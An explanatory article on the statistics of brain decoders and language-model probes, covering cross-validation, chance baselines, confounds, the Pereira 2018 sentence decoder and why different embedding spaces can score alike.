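# Control conditions for claims that decoders and probes reveal meaning in brains and language models

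## What decoders and probes do, and what is inferred from them

A brain decoder is a statistical model that takes a recording of a person's brain activity and predicts something about what the person was seeing, hearing or reading at the time. A probe is the same kind of model applied to an artificial neural network. It takes the numbers inside the network as it processes a text and predicts some property of that text. Neuroscientists have built many decoders since the early 2000s, and machine-learning researchers have built probes since about 2016. When the predictions are good, researchers in both fields often conclude that the activity represents the property, and sometimes that it represents what the text means. But other things can produce equally good predictions, so researchers have devised control conditions to find out what produced them.

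"Readout" is a convenient name for decoders and probes together, because they share nearly everything except the system that supplies the data.

### The shared procedure

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, use the same notation for decoders and probes. A researcher records the activity X that a set of stimuli evokes in a system and chooses a set of target features Y, which must be defined independently of that system. The researcher then fits a mapping F from X to Y on some of the stimuli and scores it on the rest.

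Suppose the stimuli are a few hundred nouns, including "piano". A person reads "piano" in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygenation that follow the activity of nearby neurons. The image is a grid of voxels, small cubes of brain tissue with one value each. Each value covers many neurons, around 40,000 for a typical 3 × 3 mm voxel in the primary visual cortex, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* X for "piano" is then a list of thousands of voxel values, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per voxel.

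Researchers can also give the same word, "piano", to a language model. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector at each token position. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. X for "piano" is the residual stream at that word, copied after a chosen layer. Researchers typically fit a separate probe after each layer, as *LPASS* (2025) describes, to see at which layer a property becomes easy to predict. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting what they measure.

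The target Y can be a label, such as whether the word names a musical instrument, or a vector, such as a word embedding. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, computed from the contexts in which a word occurs in text. Words with similar contexts get similar embeddings, so "piano" lies near "violin" and far from "gravel". Pereira and colleagues used embeddings as the target for a brain decoder in 2018. A readout's target space is the set of labels or vectors it is supposed to predict.

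That leaves F. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the simplest case, a linear classifier, which multiplies each voxel value by a weight, adds up the results and returns one label if the sum exceeds a threshold and the other label if it doesn't. For an embedding target the readout needs one weighted sum per dimension of the embedding, which in matrix form is

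ŷ = Wx + b,

where x is the activity for one word, W holds the weights, b is a constant offset and ŷ is the predicted vector. A nonlinear readout, for instance a small neural network, can also respond to combinations: voxel 12 counts in favour of "instrument" only when voxel 700 is low. The range of mappings that a readout can learn is its capacity. Many neuroscientists prefer linear readouts because a single downstream neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum, so a property that a linear readout can predict is in a format that the next stage could pick up. Ivanova and her co-authors think this a reasonable proxy, though they point out that many computations in dendrites are nonlinear, as are most transformations between the layers of a language model.

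Even linear readouts have a lot of freedom. With 5,000 voxels and 300 words there are many more weights than examples, and a linear map can generally reproduce any labels whatever for those 300 words, including labels out of a hat. Perfect accuracy on the training words therefore means nothing. One remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, a common choice, picks the W and b that minimise

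Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Wxᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error over the training words. The second grows with the weights, so a larger λ penalizes large weights more and makes the readout less likely to fit noise.

The other remedy is to score the readout only on data left out of the training. Cross-validation does this in rotation. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* applies it to a well-known fMRI dataset with eight object categories and twelve scanning runs. The classifier trains on eleven runs and is tested on the twelfth, and this repeats until every run has been used as test data.

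What a decoder's success shows depends on which data researchers leave out of training. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder trained on responses to particular pictures of cats and dogs. It will work on new recordings of responses to the same pictures, but so would a decoder trained on recordings from the retina, where nobody thinks there is a category "dog". To show that a region separates cats from dogs, researchers have to test the decoder on animals that were not in the training set. The same applies to words. If recordings of "piano" are in both the training and test sets, the decoder only has to recognise a pattern from training. Researchers can prevent this by leaving every recording of "piano" out of training, so that the decoder has to rely on what it learned from other words, such as "violin" and "drum".

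Finally, the score has to be compared with chance. Guessing gives 50% on average with two equally frequent classes and 12.5% with eight. With two classes, a readout that gets 30 of 50 held-out words right scores 60%, but guessing does at least that well about one time in ten. Over 500 words, guessing would almost never reach 60%. Researchers often check a score with a permutation test, in which they shuffle the labels many times, rerun the analysis each time and see where the real score falls among the shuffled ones. Scores that pass can be modest. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* used fMRI to decode which of two grating orientations a macaque was looking at. In one animal, accuracies of 66.1% in visual area V1 and 60.0% in V2 passed the permutation test, and 57.5% in V3 narrowly failed it.

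Scoring above chance is a low standard. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends on the probe, the network and the data used to train each, so the score alone is weak evidence about the network.

### Decoding and encoding

An encoding model works in the opposite direction from a decoder, predicting activity from features of the stimulus, usually one voxel at a time. Given a description of "piano", it returns the expected activity of each voxel. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2011) describes an early example from 2008, in which Mitchell and colleagues represented each everyday object by how often its name occurs with each of 25 common verbs. Those 25 numbers accurately predicted voxel activity in several brain areas.

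A decoder tests whether a property of the stimulus can be predicted from brain activity, regardless of what else affects that activity. An encoding model measures how much of the activity a set of features accounts for. If the difference between instruments and other things makes up one percent of the variation across voxels, a decoder may still score very well, while an encoding model based on that difference would explain only one percent of the variation. This makes encoding models better suited to comparing hypotheses. Naselaris and colleagues fitted two of them to responses to photographs, one with features for local edges and textures and one with labels for the type of scene. The edge model predicted activity well in early visual areas, and the scene model did so at later stages. A decoder for scene type could well have beaten chance in both sets of areas.

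Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the brain turns stimuli into activity, so an encoding model can double as a theory of what the brain computes, whereas a decoder works in the opposite direction, from activity to stimuli. But decoders have a statistical advantage over encoding models that treat each voxel separately. Noise in neighbouring voxels tends to be correlated, so a decoder can subtract a voxel that carries only noise from one that carries both noise and signal. A large decoder weight on a voxel is therefore no evidence that the voxel carries any information about the stimulus.

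### From brain decoding to network probes

The statistical methods used in decoding existed before it became popular. Engineers had used classifiers on EEG, the electrical signal at the scalp, since at least the 1980s, mostly to let people control computers, according to *MVPA-Light*. In *Multivariate pattern analysis of fMRI* (2012), Haxby traces the fMRI method to a paper on faces and objects that he and his colleagues published in 2001. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) recounts that they could tell from patterns in the temporal cortex whether a person was looking at a face, even when they left out the region that neuroscientists thought was specialised for faces. In 2003 Cox and Savoy, in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, classified responses to pictures of birds, chairs, teapots and garden gnomes. Two years later Kamitani and Tong decoded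 the orientation of lines from V1. This surprised people because the columns of neurons that respond to a given orientation are narrower than a voxel. But single voxels had slight biases towards particular orientations, which a linear classifier could combine.

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same procedure about a decade later. Belinkov dates the first studies to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on static word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. From 2016 on, several others applied the idea to sentence embeddings and translation networks. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a deep network for classifying photographs, and found that the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A later layer of such a network cannot contain more information about the photograph than the layer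 that feeds it, so the error must have fallen because the deeper layers held the information in a form that a linear classifier could use.

### Five other ways to get a good score

Researchers often infer from a decoder's or probe's score, with little further argument, that a brain region or model represents the information. Chadwick, Bonnici and Maguire (2012), in *Decoding information in the human hippocampus*, write that if a stimulus can be predicted from the activity pattern alone, "it must mean" that the region represents information about that stimulus. Belinkov quotes similar sentences from early probing papers. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the decoder's dictum and reject it.

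A property is decodable if a specified readout predicts it above chance on data the readout was not trained on. Representation is a stronger claim. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term, a pattern of activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to later stages, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A good decoding score has at least five possible explanations other than representation. Each control condition tests one of them with a comparison run that keeps the rival explanation in place and removes the claimed one. If the score hardly changes, it was poor evidence for the claim. A readout that passes one such test may still fail the others.

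*Chance or selection produced the score.* When there is no real effect, a test at the usual 5% level still gives a positive result one time in twenty. Researchers who test twenty brain regions or twenty layers, none of which carries the property, have a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result if the tests are independent. Selection can also happen earlier, for instance if researchers use the test data to pick the voxels that best distinguish instruments from other words. A permutation test accounts for this only if they repeat the selection in each shuffled run.

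*The readout learned the task itself.* A readout is trained on labelled examples, and it learns something from the labels regardless of what the activity contains. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises this concern about larger probes in particular. If "piano" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the readout can memorise that this pattern goes with "instrument". This only requires the network's pattern for "piano" to differ from its pattern for "gravel". The knowledge that pianos are instruments would then be in the readout and would have come from the labels.

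*The readout tracks a correlated property.* The instruments on the word list may be rarer or longer than the other nouns. If they are longer, a readout that tracks word length will score well on "instrument", even on held-out words from the same list, because the same correlation holds there. Such a correlated property is called a confound. The probes for malicious prompts in *False Sense of Security* (2025) appear to have tracked one, since they were nearly perfect on held-out prompts from their own datasets but performed much worse on other collections. Confounds can also arise in the measurement. V1 encodes orientation, and classifiers can decode orientation from it, but Ritchie and colleagues list several competing accounts of what the classifiers pick up, including responses to the edges of the stimulus.

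*The information is there only because the input is recoverable.* At the bottom of a transformer, the vector for "piano" is little more than a code for the token. In some sense, the vector contains everything that follows from the word's identity, including that it names an instrument, and a readout with enough capacity can extract it. Neuroscientists call the same problem "decoding from the retina". It often occurs together with the previous problem, readouts that learn the task, but it can also affect small readouts. Alain and Bengio put linear probes into an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers still reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The layers had passed the image along in a form that was easier for a linear probe to use, without the network having learned anything about digits.

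*The information is present but unused.* Even if the system has worked the property out for itself, the property may have no effect on what the system does. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing, because the network is trained before the probe and nothing in the procedure connects the probe's target with the network's output. In a brain study by Ritchie and colleagues, people judged shapes in a scanner, and the shape's category could be decoded from two parts of the visual cortex. In the lateral occipital complex, an area involved in recognising objects, it could be decoded when people answered correctly but not when they answered wrongly. In the earlier visual areas, decoding had no such relation to the answers, which suggests that only the information in the lateral occipital complex was driving behaviour. With a network, researchers can edit the activity directly. Information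 counts as used if removing or changing it alters what the system does in the way its content predicts. For example, erasing "instrument" from the vector for "piano" should make the model worse at continuing a sentence about a recital but have little effect on sentences about moving heavy furniture.

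## Decoding words and sentences from brain activity into an embedding space

A classifier can only return labels from its training set, but researchers can test a decoder that predicts word embeddings on words, and even whole sentences, that it was not trained on. Every word in the vocabulary has an embedding, so they can look up which one is nearest to the prediction.

Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues did this in the encoding direction in an influential early study, *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (2008). They showed nine people 60 nouns with pictures, five from each of 12 categories such as tools, insects and vegetables. Their model predicted each voxel's value as a weighted sum of the 25 verb co-occurrence counts described above. They fitted it to 58 nouns, predicted the brain images for the other two, and checked whether the predictions matched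 the recordings better when paired correctly than when swapped. On average, the correct pairing matched better in 77% of tests, against 50% by chance. Accuracy fell to 70% when they left the test words' whole categories out of training, and to 62% when both test words came from the same category, such as "celery" and "corn".

Ten years later, Pereira, Lou and colleagues predicted embeddings from brain activity instead, in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* (2018). They also moved beyond concrete nouns, trained their decoder on single words, and tested it on sentences.

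### How the 2018 decoder works

Scanner time limits a training set to a few hundred words at most, so the choice of words matters. Pereira and colleagues started from GloVe, a widely used set of 300-dimensional word embeddings. They clustered the vectors of about 30,000 common words into 200 groups of related words, discarded 20 groups that they found hard to interpret, and picked one representative word by hand from each of the other 180. The list has 128 nouns, 22 verbs, 29 adjectives and adverbs and one function word, including abstract words such as "ignorance".

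Sixteen people in the scanner read each of these words in a sentence, with a picture, and in a cloud of five related words. These three formats were meant to bring out one sense of the word, and each person saw each word four to six times per format. For the main analysis, the researchers averaged the responses across all three formats into one brain image per word and person. That image therefore includes responses to photographs and to neighbouring words from the same cluster, as well as to the word itself.

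They then trained a separate decoder for each person, using 170 words for training and the other 10 for testing, and rotated the words over 18 rounds until each had been in the test set. Each round had two steps.

The first step cut the roughly 50,000 voxels of grey matter to 5,000. For each voxel, the researchers measured how well it and its 26 neighbours together predicted each embedding dimension within the training words. The voxel's score was its best correlation on any dimension, and the 5,000 highest-scoring voxels were kept. Because the 10 test words weren't used in this selection, it couldn't inflate the test score.

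In the second step, they fitted the ridge regression given above to these 5,000 voxels, separately for each of the 300 embedding dimensions. They chose a separate penalty λ for each dimension, again using only the training words. The 300 outputs form the decoded vector ŷ for a new recording.

A decoder of this kind depends heavily on the spread of its training words. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, show that a ridge decoder's prediction is always a weighted mixture of the training targets,

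ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ,

where the new recording determines only the weights mᵢ. (This is exact if all dimensions share one λ, and approximate if they don't.) If the training words were all animals and tools, every prediction would be a blend of animals and tools, whatever the person was reading. In their simulations, decoders trained on a few clusters never identified items from a new cluster, however much data they had. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions in the target space. A set of 180 words can't span all 300 GloVe dimensions, but it should come much closer than 60 concrete nouns from 12 categories.

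### Pairwise and rank accuracy

The decoded vector never equals the embedding of any word, so Pereira and colleagues used two rules for what counts as a success.

Pairwise accuracy takes two test words, i and j, and asks whether their decoded vectors fit the two embeddings better the right way round. *Cross-view Brain Decoding* (2022) gives the version that many later studies use. With r for correlation, a pair counts as correct if

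r(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + r(ŷⱼ, yⱼ) > r(ŷᵢ, yⱼ) + r(ŷⱼ, yᵢ).

Pereira and colleagues used a slightly different rule, counting a pair as correct if the highest of the four correlations was between a decoded vector and the vector for its own word. Under either rule, the score is the fraction of correct pairs, and chance is 0.5.

Rank accuracy compares one decoded vector with the embeddings of all n candidates and sorts them by similarity. If the correct word comes in position r, the score is

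1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1),

which is 1 at the top of the list, 0 at the bottom and 0.5 on average by chance. It is also the fraction of wrong candidates that the correct one beats, so the two measures are close relatives. Both give credit for getting near the right word.

### Results for concepts and sentences

For held-out words, the mean pairwise accuracy was 0.77 and the mean rank accuracy was 0.74, so the correct word ranked about 48th out of 180 on average. Every participant scored significantly above chance on a strict test. The 180 words make 16,110 pairs, but each decoded vector appears in 179 of them, so Pereira and colleagues calculated significance as if they had only 180 independent pairs.

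Pairwise accuracy was 0.73 with pictures alone, 0.69 with sentences and 0.64 with word clouds, and with word clouds only 7 of the 16 people were significantly above chance. Pictures may have done best because they fixed the intended sense most clearly. Part of their score could also have come from what the photographs looked like, since photographs of related things tend to look alike.

The sentence experiments avoid that problem because they used only text. In Experiment 2, eight of the participants read 384 sentences from 96 short encyclopedia-style passages. The passages covered 24 topics, with four passages each; the musical instruments topic, for instance, had passages on the clarinet, accordion, piano and violin. The researchers trained each person's decoder on all 180 words and applied it to the sentence recordings without retraining. The target for each sentence was the average of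 the GloVe vectors of its content words.

Pairwise accuracy was 0.81 for sentences from different topics, such as one about an accordion and one about a butterfly. It fell to 0.70 for sentences from different passages on the same topic (accordion and clarinet), and only slightly further, to 0.68, for sentences from the same passage (both about the accordion). Rank accuracy among all 384 sentences was 0.76.

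The target is an average of word vectors, so it contains no word order. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same target, so even a perfect score would not show that the decoder had recovered who did what to whom. When Pereira and colleagues replaced GloVe with skip-thought vectors, which a network computes from the whole sentence, the results were virtually the same. *Brain2Word* (2020) reports that Gauthier and Ivanova later got similar scores with vectors from image captioning and translation networks. A good score is therefore weak evidence for any particular embedding space.

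### The study's own controls

Pereira and colleagues checked several rival explanations themselves.

*New stimuli.* A decoder can do well by picking up quirks of one stimulus set or scanning session. Here the researchers trained the decoder on brain responses to single words and tested it on responses, recorded in other sessions, to sentences written independently of the word list. In Experiment 3, the funding agency supplied the texts and the researchers ran the experiment after delivering the decoder, so they couldn't have tuned it to the new sentences. For six participants and 243 sentences on 24 new topics, the pairwise accuracies were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.70, slightly better than in Experiment 2. These results make memorised patterns and overfitting very unlikely explanations. They are weaker evidence against explanations based on properties that accompany meaning in any English text, since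 the new sentences would have those properties too.

*Number of content words.* Longer sentences might evoke stronger activity, and their averaged vectors would differ systematically from those of shorter ones. A decoder that relied only on length would do well on pairs of unequal length but perform at chance when the lengths were equal. The researchers grouped the sentence pairs by their difference in content words, from zero to nine. Accuracy was about the same in every group, with a slight rise in the 1–2% of pairs that differed by five or more. Content-word count therefore does not explain the decoder's accuracy, though the analysis did not cover the length or frequency of individual words.

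*Location in the brain.* If the decoder relied on how the text looked on the screen, voxels in visual areas should do most of the work. Pereira and colleagues repeated the analysis with voxels from one large-scale network at a time, which gave these pairwise accuracies in Experiment 2:

| Voxels available to the decoder | Approximate number | Different topics | Same topic, different passages | Same passage |
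|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 50,000 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Language network | 4,670 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Task-positive network | 11,630 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Default mode network | 6,490 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Visual network | 8,170 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Rest of the brain | 20,000 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Decoding worked best from the language network, although it is the smallest, and worst from the visual network. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the decoded information is not primarily visual. That seems right, but the visual network's score of 0.65 is still well above chance, even though no pictures were on the screen. Mental imagery or the layout of the text could explain this. The analysis also shows only where the information can be found, and voxels in the language network could carry something other than meaning that helps to tell sentences apart.

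*Word spotting.* In a more open-ended test, Pereira and colleagues dropped the list of candidate sentences and ranked all of the vocabulary's roughly 30,000 words by their similarity to the decoded vector. A sentence's score was the rank accuracy of its best-ranked word. The median score was 0.96 in both experiments, but choosing the best of several words raises the score even when the ranking is random. For a sentence with five content words, the best of five random ranks has a median of 0.87. They therefore simulated random ranks for every sentence, which gave medians of 0.86 and 0.88 for the two experiments.

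So 0.96 should be compared with 0.86 or 0.88, not 0.5. It is still clearly better, although in a vocabulary of 30,000 it corresponds to a rank of only about 1,200 for the best-placed word. More impressively, 24% of sentences in Experiment 2 and 33% in Experiment 3 had a word in the top 1%, compared with about 5% expected from five random ranks. One weakness is that the simulation gives every word the same chance of a high rank, while some words may be so central in the embedding space that they rank high for almost any decoded vector. Scoring each sentence against a vector decoded from a different sentence would have tested this.

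### What one yes/no property would score

To see how much a decoder would have to recover to reach 0.77 and 0.74, suppose it recovers only one yes/no property, such as whether the word names something one can touch. Suppose also that the property splits the 180 words into halves of 90 and that the decoder always gets it right. It then returns one vector for all the touchable things and another for the rest, and each vector lies closer to every embedding in its own half than to any in the other half.

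For pairwise accuracy, 90 × 90 = 8,100 of the 16,110 pairs have one word from each half, and the decoder gets all of them right. In the other 8,010 pairs both words are from the same half, so it gets about 4,005 right by luck. The score is

(8,100 + 4,005)/16,110 ≈ 0.75.

For rank accuracy, the correct word is always somewhere among the first 90, at position 45.5 on average. The score is

1 − 44.5/179 ≈ 0.75.

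This decoder couldn't tell "piano" from "shovel", yet it would nearly match the study's pairwise score for concepts and slightly beat its rank score.

Shirakawa and colleagues derive the general formula. If a test set has k equally large categories, and a decoder is at chance within a category but picks correctly between categories with probability q, then with many test items

pairwise accuracy = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q.

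With q = 1, this gives 75% for two categories and 95% for ten. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, points out the ten-category figure and concludes that pairwise accuracy alone is no evidence that the decoder recovered the particular image. The same applies to particular words.

The example shows how coarse the two measures are, but not what Pereira and colleagues' decoder did. Their sentence results are evidence against the decoder having used only one yes/no property. Two sentences about an accordion will usually share any given property of this kind, so a decoder that used only one should score close to 0.5 on pairs from the same passage. For such a decoder to score 0.68, as the real one did, the property would have to differ in 36% of these pairs, and the decoder would have to read it without error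 from noisy recordings. The real decoder also scored 0.81 on pairs from different topics. The best possible yes/no split of 24 equally large topics separates only 52% of those pairs, which would limit accuracy to about 0.76.

A few graded properties, such as how concrete or emotional a sentence is, are much harder to rule out as an explanation. A decoder that recovered several of them imperfectly could well score in this range. It would still be recovering information related to meaning, but far less than "decoding the meaning of a sentence" suggests.

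Decoders can perform worse on stricter measures. The survey *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023) reports that Minnema and Herbelot scored decoders in 2019 with pairwise accuracy, rank, cosine distance, explained variance and a comparison of similarity structures, and got positive results only with pairwise accuracy. Pereira and colleagues, however, found a moderate match in similarity structure. The similarities between decoded vectors and sentence embeddings correlated with those among the embeddings themselves at 0.32 in Experiment 2 and 0.39 in Experiment 3.

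Researchers still use pairwise accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *An fMRI Dataset for Concept Representation with Semantic Feature Annotations*, applied the 2018 method to 672 Chinese words and 11 people. Scores were above chance for every participant, which the team took as evidence that the recordings encode semantic information. *Towards semantic reconstruction of individual words from fnirs using clip loss* (2026) decodes words from blood oxygenation measured with near-infrared light, and also scores its predictions by matching pairs.

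### Single words from MEG and EEG

fMRI is too slow to separate the words of a normal sentence, since each image reflects several seconds of reading or listening. EEG and MEG, which records the magnetic fields of brain activity outside the head, are fast enough but noisy. d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, combined nine datasets in which 723 people read or listened to Dutch, English or French. Their target was a 1,024-dimensional vector for each word, taken from the middle layer of the language model T5, which received the word without its context.

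They also used a harder score, top-10 accuracy. They ranked the 250 most frequent words of a dataset by similarity to the decoded vector and counted a prediction as correct if the true word was among the first ten. Chance is 10/250, or 4%. They averaged the results for each word first and then across words, so that frequent words like "the" and "and" didn't dominate.

Their linear baseline was again ridge regression. They fitted a separate regression for each moment from half a second before the word to 2.5 seconds after it, using all sensors at that moment to predict the embedding. The predictions correlated most strongly with the true embeddings within the first half-second. Even in the best datasets, top-10 accuracy was only about 6%, which is statistically significant but too low for practical use.

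The deep model first uses a convolutional network to convert the three seconds of signal after each word's onset into a vector. This network has a separate layer for each participant to account for differences between people. A transformer then adjusts each word's vector using the vectors of the other words in the sentence. Training moves each decoded vector closer to the embedding of its own word and farther from those of other words in the same batch. The model reached up to 37% accuracy. Adding the transformer raised accuracy by about half on average compared with the convolutional network alone.

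The linear baseline and the deep model differed in more than nonlinearity, so nonlinearity alone can't be credited with the jump from 6% to 37%. The baseline used a single moment of signal from one person, while the deep model had three seconds of signal, the rest of the sentence and training data from many people. The transformer wasn't pretrained on text, but it could have learned from the training sentences which kinds of words tend to follow each other. A readout with this much capacity can also do more of the computation itself, rather than relying on what is already explicit in the brain activity.

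Top-10 accuracy is easier to interpret than pairwise accuracy. A decoder that perfectly recovered one yes/no property would narrow 250 words down to 125 and score 10/125, or 8%, which is higher than the linear baseline's score. A score of 37% is equivalent to always narrowing the 250 words down to 27 and choosing among those at random, which takes slightly more than three perfectly recovered yes/no properties. Noise seems to lower the score considerably. In a dataset of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, averaging the predictions for eight occurrences of the same word raised accuracy to nearly 80%.

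These scores come mostly from words that also occurred in training. d’Ascoli and colleagues never put the same sentence in both the training and test sets, even when different people had read it, but common words occur in both. Accuracy was lower for words absent from training, though still significantly above chance. They suggest that accuracy fell because these words are rare, and it did rise with the number of times a word had occurred in training. Memorising patterns for familiar words would produce the same trend, so the above-chance accuracy on unseen words is better evidence that the decoder learned something general about the embedding space.

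The decoder's mistakes give some idea of what it learned. For "night", the five highest-ranked words were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". But wrong predictions also matched the true word in part of speech and in length more often than chance, so words that are close in the embedding space aren't always close in meaning.

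## Whether a good score identifies the embedding space as the brain's own

Pereira and colleagues decoded brain recordings into skip-thought vectors about as well as into GloVe vectors, though at most one of these can be the format the brain uses. The same recordings can be decoded into both for a simple mathematical reason.

### Why related spaces give similar scores

Put the recordings for the training words into a matrix X and their embeddings into a matrix Y₁, each with one row per word, and subtract the averages so that the constant b drops out. Ridge regression then has an exact solution,

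B₁ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY₁,

where I is the identity matrix and XB₁ gives the predicted embeddings. (B₁ is the earlier W with rows and columns swapped.) Now take a second embedding space that is a linear transformation of the first, Y₂ = Y₁A. Its decoder is

B₂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY₁A = B₁A.

For any matrix A, the decoder for the second space is the decoder for the first followed by multiplication by A, as long as all dimensions share one λ.

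Suppose a space has two dimensions, one for how alive a thing is and one for how large it is. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new dimensions, one proportional to aliveness plus size and the other to aliveness minus size. Neither corresponds to an ordinary concept, but the distances and angles between words stay the same, and so does any score based on cosine similarity, which depends only on angles. If a brain area had one group of neurons for aliveness and another for size, decoding into the rotated space would work exactly as well as decoding into the original. *Representational models* similarly points out that infinitely many sets of features span the same space, so an encoding model's success is not evidence for the particular features its designers chose.

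A can also discard information. If A removes size, a decoder can still predict the remaining dimension as well as before, even though the target space lacks half of what the area stores.

This matters even when the two spaces aren't exact transformations of each other. Suppose a decoder's predictions correlate at 0.5 with one dimension of the first space, and this dimension correlates at 0.6 with a dimension of the second. If brain activity is related to the second dimension only through the first, the predictions will correlate with the second at about 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With 384 independent sentences, 95% of chance correlations fall between −0.1 and 0.1, so 0.3 would be highly significant. A space with only a partial relation to the brain's own format can therefore easily pass a test against chance.

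Embedding spaces built by different methods are often closely related. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) measures this for 17 current language models. For each word, it uses a vector that pushes a model towards predicting that word. Pushing a model towards "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely, and these side effects show how the model's words are related. A rotation fitted on 6,000 words mapped the vectors for 300 other words from one model into another. In the middle layers, the side effects of the rotated vectors correlated at 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map. These vectors differ from the embeddings in most brain studies, but if they are typical, a linear readout will give little basis for preferring one model's space to another's.

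### Seven target spaces for the same brain data

Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, tested how well decoding can distinguish between target spaces. They reused Pereira and colleagues' recordings of people reading 384 sentences and the ridge decoder, changing only the target. The seven targets came from models built for different purposes. One used word co-occurrence, while others were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, translate, match captions with images, or classify text as positive or negative.

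They scored each target by the average rank of the correct sentence among all 384. Guessing gives an average rank of about 192. The best targets gave one near 100, a rank accuracy of about 0.74. Every target except sentiment beat chance, and the top four did not differ significantly from one another.

A model that matches captions with images does a different task from one that translates, and the brain can hardly be organised around both. Gauthier and Ivanova fitted regressions between the target spaces and found that most of the neural network spaces partly predicted each other. A decoder that can predict one of these spaces can therefore partly predict the others.

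The failure of the sentiment model shows that the method doesn't work with just any target. But that failure may reflect the sentences more than the brain, since an encyclopedia-style sentence about how an accordion works has little sentiment to represent. The tie among the top four is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a test on a few participants can miss real differences. Still, a researcher who had tried only one of the four would not have known that the others worked about as well.

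Gauthier and Ivanova recommend three changes to decoding studies. Researchers should link the features they decode to a mechanism that produces or uses them, especially if a feature counts as a representation only when something uses it. They should test subsets of a model's features separately, as well as the full model, to see which brain regions work with which features. They should also measure how much of the brain's response each part of the model explains. This requires encoding models, because a decoder can't identify the full set of features that drive a region.

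### Different codes with a systematic relation

A decoder can succeed even when the target space and the brain's format are not linear transformations of each other. For example, decimal and binary notation represent the same numbers, but no matrix converts the digits of one into the digits of the other. Suppose the 17 binary digits of each number from 0 to 99,999 stand for 17 voxels, and its five decimal digits are the features. A linear regression trained on 90% of the numbers can then predict the binary patterns of the rest well enough that the correct pattern ranks, on average, above about 70% of the candidates, compared with 50% by chance.

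The regression succeeds because some binary digits are nearly linear functions of the decimal digits. The highest binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so the first decimal digit predicts it well. The lowest binary digit is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, a pattern that a weighted sum of decimal digits can hardly capture. But the regression can beat chance by predicting only some of the binary digits, so its success does not show that the "voxels" use decimal notation.

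The same could happen with words. The 25 verbs in Mitchell and colleagues' model included sensory and motor ones such as "taste" and "eat". The model's success is compatible with a brain that stores nouns as combinations of sensory and motor features. It is equally compatible with a more abstract format, provided that things with similar sensory features tend to have similar abstract codes. The result does count against an arbitrary format, in which the codes for "celery" and "corn" would be unrelated, because a model trained on some words could not then predict the activity for new ones.

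*The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging* describes a similar problem in vision. At a coarse scale, the part of the visual field a voxel responds to determines which direction of motion it prefers. A decoder for motion direction may therefore be using information about location.

Researchers can detect a mismatch by comparing a model's score with the noise ceiling, an estimate of the score that a perfect model would get given the noise in the recordings. Decimal features identify patterns perfectly when each decimal digit is replaced by its own letter, because the relation is one-to-one, but they identify binary patterns with a rank accuracy of only 0.70. Since there is no noise in this example, the gap shows that the decimal features are missing something. In brain data, researchers need a good estimate of the ceiling to tell a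 wrong model from a noisy recording.

### Comparing how much each space explains

Encoding models can distinguish between some target spaces that decoders can't. Removing half the dimensions of a space doesn't affect how well a decoder predicts the other half, but it prevents an encoding model from accounting for activity that depends on the removed dimensions.

Sassenhagen and Fiebach (2020), in *Traces of Meaning Itself*, compared two kinds of space using EEG recordings of 75 people reading 960 isolated English nouns and 35 people reading 150 isolated German ones. One encoding model used 300-dimensional word vectors learned from text. The other described each word by its distance from every other word in WordNet, a hand-built taxonomy in which a robin is a kind of bird, or in WordNet's German equivalent.

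Both kinds of model predicted the EEG for new words. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appeared, the word vectors accounted for about 5% of the variance in English and 7% in German, significantly more than the taxonomies did. This favours learned vectors over "is a kind of" relations, at least for these recordings. But Sassenhagen and Fiebach also tried other English word vectors, with different algorithms, training texts and lengths, and all of them predicted the EEG above chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence that this family of spaces fits the EEG than that the brain uses any particular one of them.

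The researchers also controlled for the number of features, which can affect the score. The English taxonomy model had 960 features per word and the vector model had 300. Replacing each word's vector with its similarities to all the words gave both models the same number of features, and the results were the same.

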